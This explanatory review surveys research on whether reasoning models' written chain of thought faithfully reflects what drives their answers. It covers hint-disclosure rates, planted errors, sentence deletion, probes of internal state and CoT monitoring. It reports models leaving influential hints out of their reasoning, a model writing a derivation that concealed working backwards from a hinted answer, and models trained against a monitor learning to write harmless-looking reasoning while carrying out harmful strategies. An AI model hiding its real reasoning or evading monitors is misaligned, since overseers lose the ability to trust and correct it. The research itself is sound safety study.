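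In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the hint test on reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so longer explanations were not more honest.

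Later results cover a much wider range. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions, 300 from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases involving written hints. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, average disclosure was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference. OLMo-3.1 and QwQ both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 81.0% and 56.3% respectively.

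DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the graders applied different standards. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the grader as well as the model.

The table shows how much the results depend on the type of hint and the grader. The alternative grader searched each trace for telling phrases, then passed any trace without a match to a panel of three models.

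| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Disclosure according to Sonnet | Disclosure according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| What the automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |

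The last row matters most for agents, because their prompts usually contain their own earlier actions. Gemma kept its earlier answer much more often when that answer was visible than when it was hidden, and these results suggest that models' stated reasoning often omits this kind of influence.

Part of the low figure may come from models switching to the hinted option by chance, though. Young also moved that option to the top of the list without adding any text, and models switched to it in 186 cases. If they pick a given wrong answer about that often by chance, the hint caused only 464 of the 650 switches in the last row, and the disclosure rate could be as high as 50%. The same correction raises the rate for the leaked answer key only from 79% to 84%.

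### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The two graders disagree most about hints that give a professor's opinion. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, found 883 cases in which the phrase search and panel counted a trace as disclosing the opinion and Sonnet did not, and 2 cases of the reverse. The phrase search accepts any mention of the opinion, and no later step reviews its matches. A trace therefore counts as disclosing the opinion even if the model writes that a professor favours B and then argues for B on its merits. Sonnet was told to judge whether the model relied on the hint to reach its answer.

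Overall, the phrase search and panel gave a rate of 82.6%, compared with Sonnet's 69.7%. The models' ranking also depended on the grader. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the phrase search and panel but seventh with Sonnet. Young gives 74.4% for the phrase search without the panel, but the breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%. Young did not validate either method against human judgments, so it isn't clear which is more accurate.

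The stricter standard seems more appropriate for a study of beliefs, because a mention of the hint shows only that the model detected it. A mention may be enough for someone monitoring a model for misconduct.

A model can also mention a hint in its reasoning but omit it from its final answer, so someone who reads only the answer would miss it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for hint-related keywords in 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint to a wrong answer. The keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the final answer in 32.4%, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B used a keyword in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its 819 final answers.

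These figures probably exaggerate the gap. The keywords include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer. The prompt also told the models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to explain it. Still, a researcher who reads only the final message will probably miss influences that the model discussed in its reasoning, as will other agents in a game, which usually see only that message.

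Some researchers also check whether models mention a hint that didn't change their answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* (Meek and colleagues, 2025) reports that models kept their correct answers in 67% to 76% of cases and that many still didn't mention the misleading hint. The paper calls this hidden unfaithfulness. But if the hint had no effect, the model didn't leave out a cause of its answer. The problem is instead that the omission makes the trace less useful to a monitor looking for attempts at manipulation.

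### Altered and shortened reasoning

Researchers use hints to test whether a model's reasoning trace leaves out a cause of its answer. They can also edit the trace to test whether the written reasoning affects the answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut traces short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. The effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that much of the variation in how far a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning follows the difficulty of the task. They took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly and changed one step in its reasoning, for example by replacing a 2 with a 7 or inserting a confident statement of a wrong answer. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The planted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases in school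 arithmetic, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Gemma's original accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

The errors were numerical in arithmetic but verbal in the other two sets, so Jia and Mu also tested the opposite pairings. Verbal errors in school arithmetic carried through only 6.5% of the time, while numerical errors in a harder arithmetic task did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the kind of error. Models also make more mistakes on hard questions when no error is planted, but the continuations that went wrong reused more of the planted words than those that ignored the error, so chance mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

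If a mistake planted in a model's reasoning doesn't change its answer, the reasoning may still have mattered, because the model can spot the mistake and correct it in writing. It is hard to tell how often this happens. Among continuations that avoided a wrong answer, the share in which Gemma seemed to ignore the error silently ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions Jia and Mu gave to the model that graded them.

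In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models and asked each model for its answer again. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of school arithmetic problems without written steps and 96% with them, but deleting a step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. They call this kind of reasoning scaffolding, because the model needs to write something but no particular step is essential. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive, deleting a sentence changed its answer 0.1% of the time, and they call its reasoning decorative.

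That conclusion is too strong when all the evidence points the same way. After A, A, A, A in the two-type game, the odds for type S are 16 to 1. Removing any one of the four moves lowers the odds to 8 to 1, and the agent should still play A. An observation can therefore affect the belief even if deleting it leaves the action unchanged. In line with this, three models whose answers usually stayed the same after a deletion gave different answers 28% to 35% of the time when a review contained conflicting signals.

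Basu and Chakraborty single out OpenAI's o4-mini as a genuine reasoner. On the film reviews, deleting a sentence changed its answer 88% of the time, and a single sentence led to the original answer only 1.6% of the time. But there were only two possible answers, so random guessing would have matched the original about half the time. The much lower rate suggests that o4-mini often gave no usable answer to the shortened prompts, like the models that ran out of tokens in the bluffing game. The results for DeepSeek-R1 are easier to believe. A distilled 32-billion-parameter version changed its answer after 91% of deletions in arithmetic and 40% in the film reviews.

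### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

A model may be able to give its final answer well before its trace reveals it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the network's activity, made the model answer immediately, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge from the text alone whether the model had committed to an answer.

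On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start of the reasoning, while Gemini could identify the answer only later. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe assigned more than 90% confidence to DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through the four options three times. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

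Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its internal state even on the hard GPQA questions. Smaller models in the DeepSeek-R1 family settled on an answer later than large ones did on the same questions, presumably because they could answer fewer of them without reasoning.

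"Theater" is a loaded word for this. A person who is 90% sure of an answer may sensibly check the alternatives, and usually keeping the first answer doesn't make the checking a performance. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the model's accuracy. The 3% loss gives a rough idea of how much the further checking contributed to accuracy.

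A model's written changes of mind seem to reflect, at least in part, real changes in its beliefs. In a question about Python, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer for an older version of the language, then noticed the version number, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer at about the same time. Across traces, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking together occurred 4.5 times per 100 steps where the probe was less confident and 2.0 times where it was more confident. These figures support a connection, but the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief. Neither the shift in the network nor the sentence announcing it consistently came first.

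Comparing a model's stated reasoning with its internal activity can also reveal causes that the reasoning omits. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that gave a cosine as 0.8, but tracing its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to find a value that would produce that answer. Each step contributed to the next, but the explanation as a whole was misleading because it left out the hint's influence.

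Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, searched five small models more systematically for internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Removing these features sharply reduced the probability of the answer, while removing other features at random barely reduced it. Some of the important features corresponded to concepts that the model never mentioned in its trace. However, the study included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so it provides little evidence about cases where reasoning changed the answer.

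A correct answer doesn't show that the stated reasoning is logically sound either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how far models relied on earlier text that did not logically support the next step, in mathematics and in questions requiring several facts. Models did this more when they were uncertain about the answer, but it was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right.

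### Changed inputs and stated weights

A stated reason implies predictions about other cases, which researchers can test by changing the input. If an agent writes that it plays A because its opponent usually plays A, it should switch when the history contains mostly Bs. It should keep choosing the same option, under its new label, when the researcher swaps the two labels and adjusts the history to match. The hint test is a special case in which the researcher adds a single cause and checks whether the stated reasoning mentions it.

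Researchers can also ask for the causes in numerical form. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini could report how heavily they weighed different features of a choice. In outline, a model scores each option as

value = sum over features of weight × amount of the feature

and picks the option with the highest value. Suppose a model choosing a flat gives natural light a weight of 0.8 and quiet a weight of 0.2. A flat with 6 for light and 2 for quiet is worth 5.2, and one with 3 for light and 9 for quiet is worth 4.2, so the model should take the brighter one. With enough choices, a researcher can estimate the weights and compare them with the weights the model states.

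Plunkett and colleagues generated the weights at random and trained the models on choices that followed them, without telling the models what the weights were. Because the weights were random, a model couldn't report them correctly by repeating common opinions about flats, which is how Nisbett and Wilson thought people explained their choices. The models reported their weights fairly accurately. Further training on correct reports made their reports more accurate, including for decisions whose weights the researchers had not trained into the models.

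This is some of the best evidence that models can describe what drives their choices, but it concerns a stable tendency over many choices. A model might correctly report that it generally favours light without being able to report that a professor's opinion changed one particular answer. The models could also have inferred their weights by working through several hypothetical choices. Their reports would still be useful for predicting their behaviour.

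Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat a faithful self-description as one consistent with the model's behaviour and propose training for this consistency directly. Training can achieve it by changing either the description or the behaviour. A researcher who wants to know why a model made a past choice needs training to correct the description, because changing the model's later behaviour doesn't make the old explanation true.

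### Incomplete but informative traces

Barez and colleagues conclude that a trace can't count as an explanation without further checks. They also think that many researchers ignore the problem. Of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought that they had GPT-4o classify, 217 contained arguments or methods that depended on traces being faithful. (The first version of their paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), reported 244.) One reason they give for unfaithfulness is that a network computes many things in parallel while a trace presents one sequence of steps. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one.

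METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, is more optimistic. It gave models clues to problems they could not otherwise solve and had an automated monitor read the traces. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, its trace almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect that it had used the clue. A reader's reply to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* on the forum LessWrong makes a similar point about the Anthropic results. It argues that following a simple hint takes so little thought that a model can do it without writing anything, but that a model would probably have to write out its reasoning to carry out a complicated scheme.

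The two positions are largely compatible. METR's claim is about detecting whether a model used something complicated, while Barez and colleagues set a standard for fully explaining an answer. The latter also accept that traces can be useful for monitoring and that models may depend on them in difficult tasks. The work on altered reasoning and on probes supports METR's distinction, since in both cases traces mattered more on harder questions.

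But which tasks are hard depends on the model. Larger models settled on MMLU answers earlier in their reasoning, so a newer model may not need to write out the steps that an older one needed for the same task. METR's 2025 finding therefore doesn't guarantee that the same tasks will leave readable evidence in newer models.

Training can also make stated reasoning a less reliable guide to a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who trained models with a reward that depended partly on a monitor's verdict on their written reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the models' behaviour had improved.

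### Inferences about belief and strategy

A reasoning trace is good evidence of what a model can work out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated one level further in a beauty contest and then returned to its earlier number, so it could clearly reason more deeply than its answer suggests. But missing steps in a trace don't show that a model can't reason that far, since it can reach a high level without writing out all the steps.

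If a model gets a different result without writing out a long calculation, it is also fairly safe to say that the calculation produced its belief. Gemma 4 31B, for example, came much closer to the exact probabilities for the invented proteins when it wrote out the densities. The written steps very probably explain the improvement, although this comparison alone can't rule out that the extra tokens helped regardless of their content. Planting an error in one of the densities would settle this, because if the final probability moved as the error implied, the model must have used that number.

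A stated motive is weaker evidence of why a model made a choice than a calculation is. In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 models stopped writing about trust and defected. The timing is good evidence that the last round affected both the writing and the move, but it doesn't show that the models had valued trust until then. They may have cooperated because it was profitable and described this as trust. A researcher could test this by making cooperation unprofitable in an earlier round and leaving the rest of the game unchanged.

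The riskiest inferences are those from silence. Suppose a cue influences a model's choice in half of all cases. The model mentions the cue 25% of the time when it had an influence and 5% of the time when it had none. If the trace doesn't mention the cue, the probability that it influenced the choice is

(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.44

so the silence has lowered it only from 50% to 44%. With a disclosure rate of 90%, the same silence would lower it to about 10%. Rates for planted hints have varied across almost this whole range, and for most of the influences on an agent in a game, such as the order of the options or its own earlier moves, nobody has measured the rate at all.
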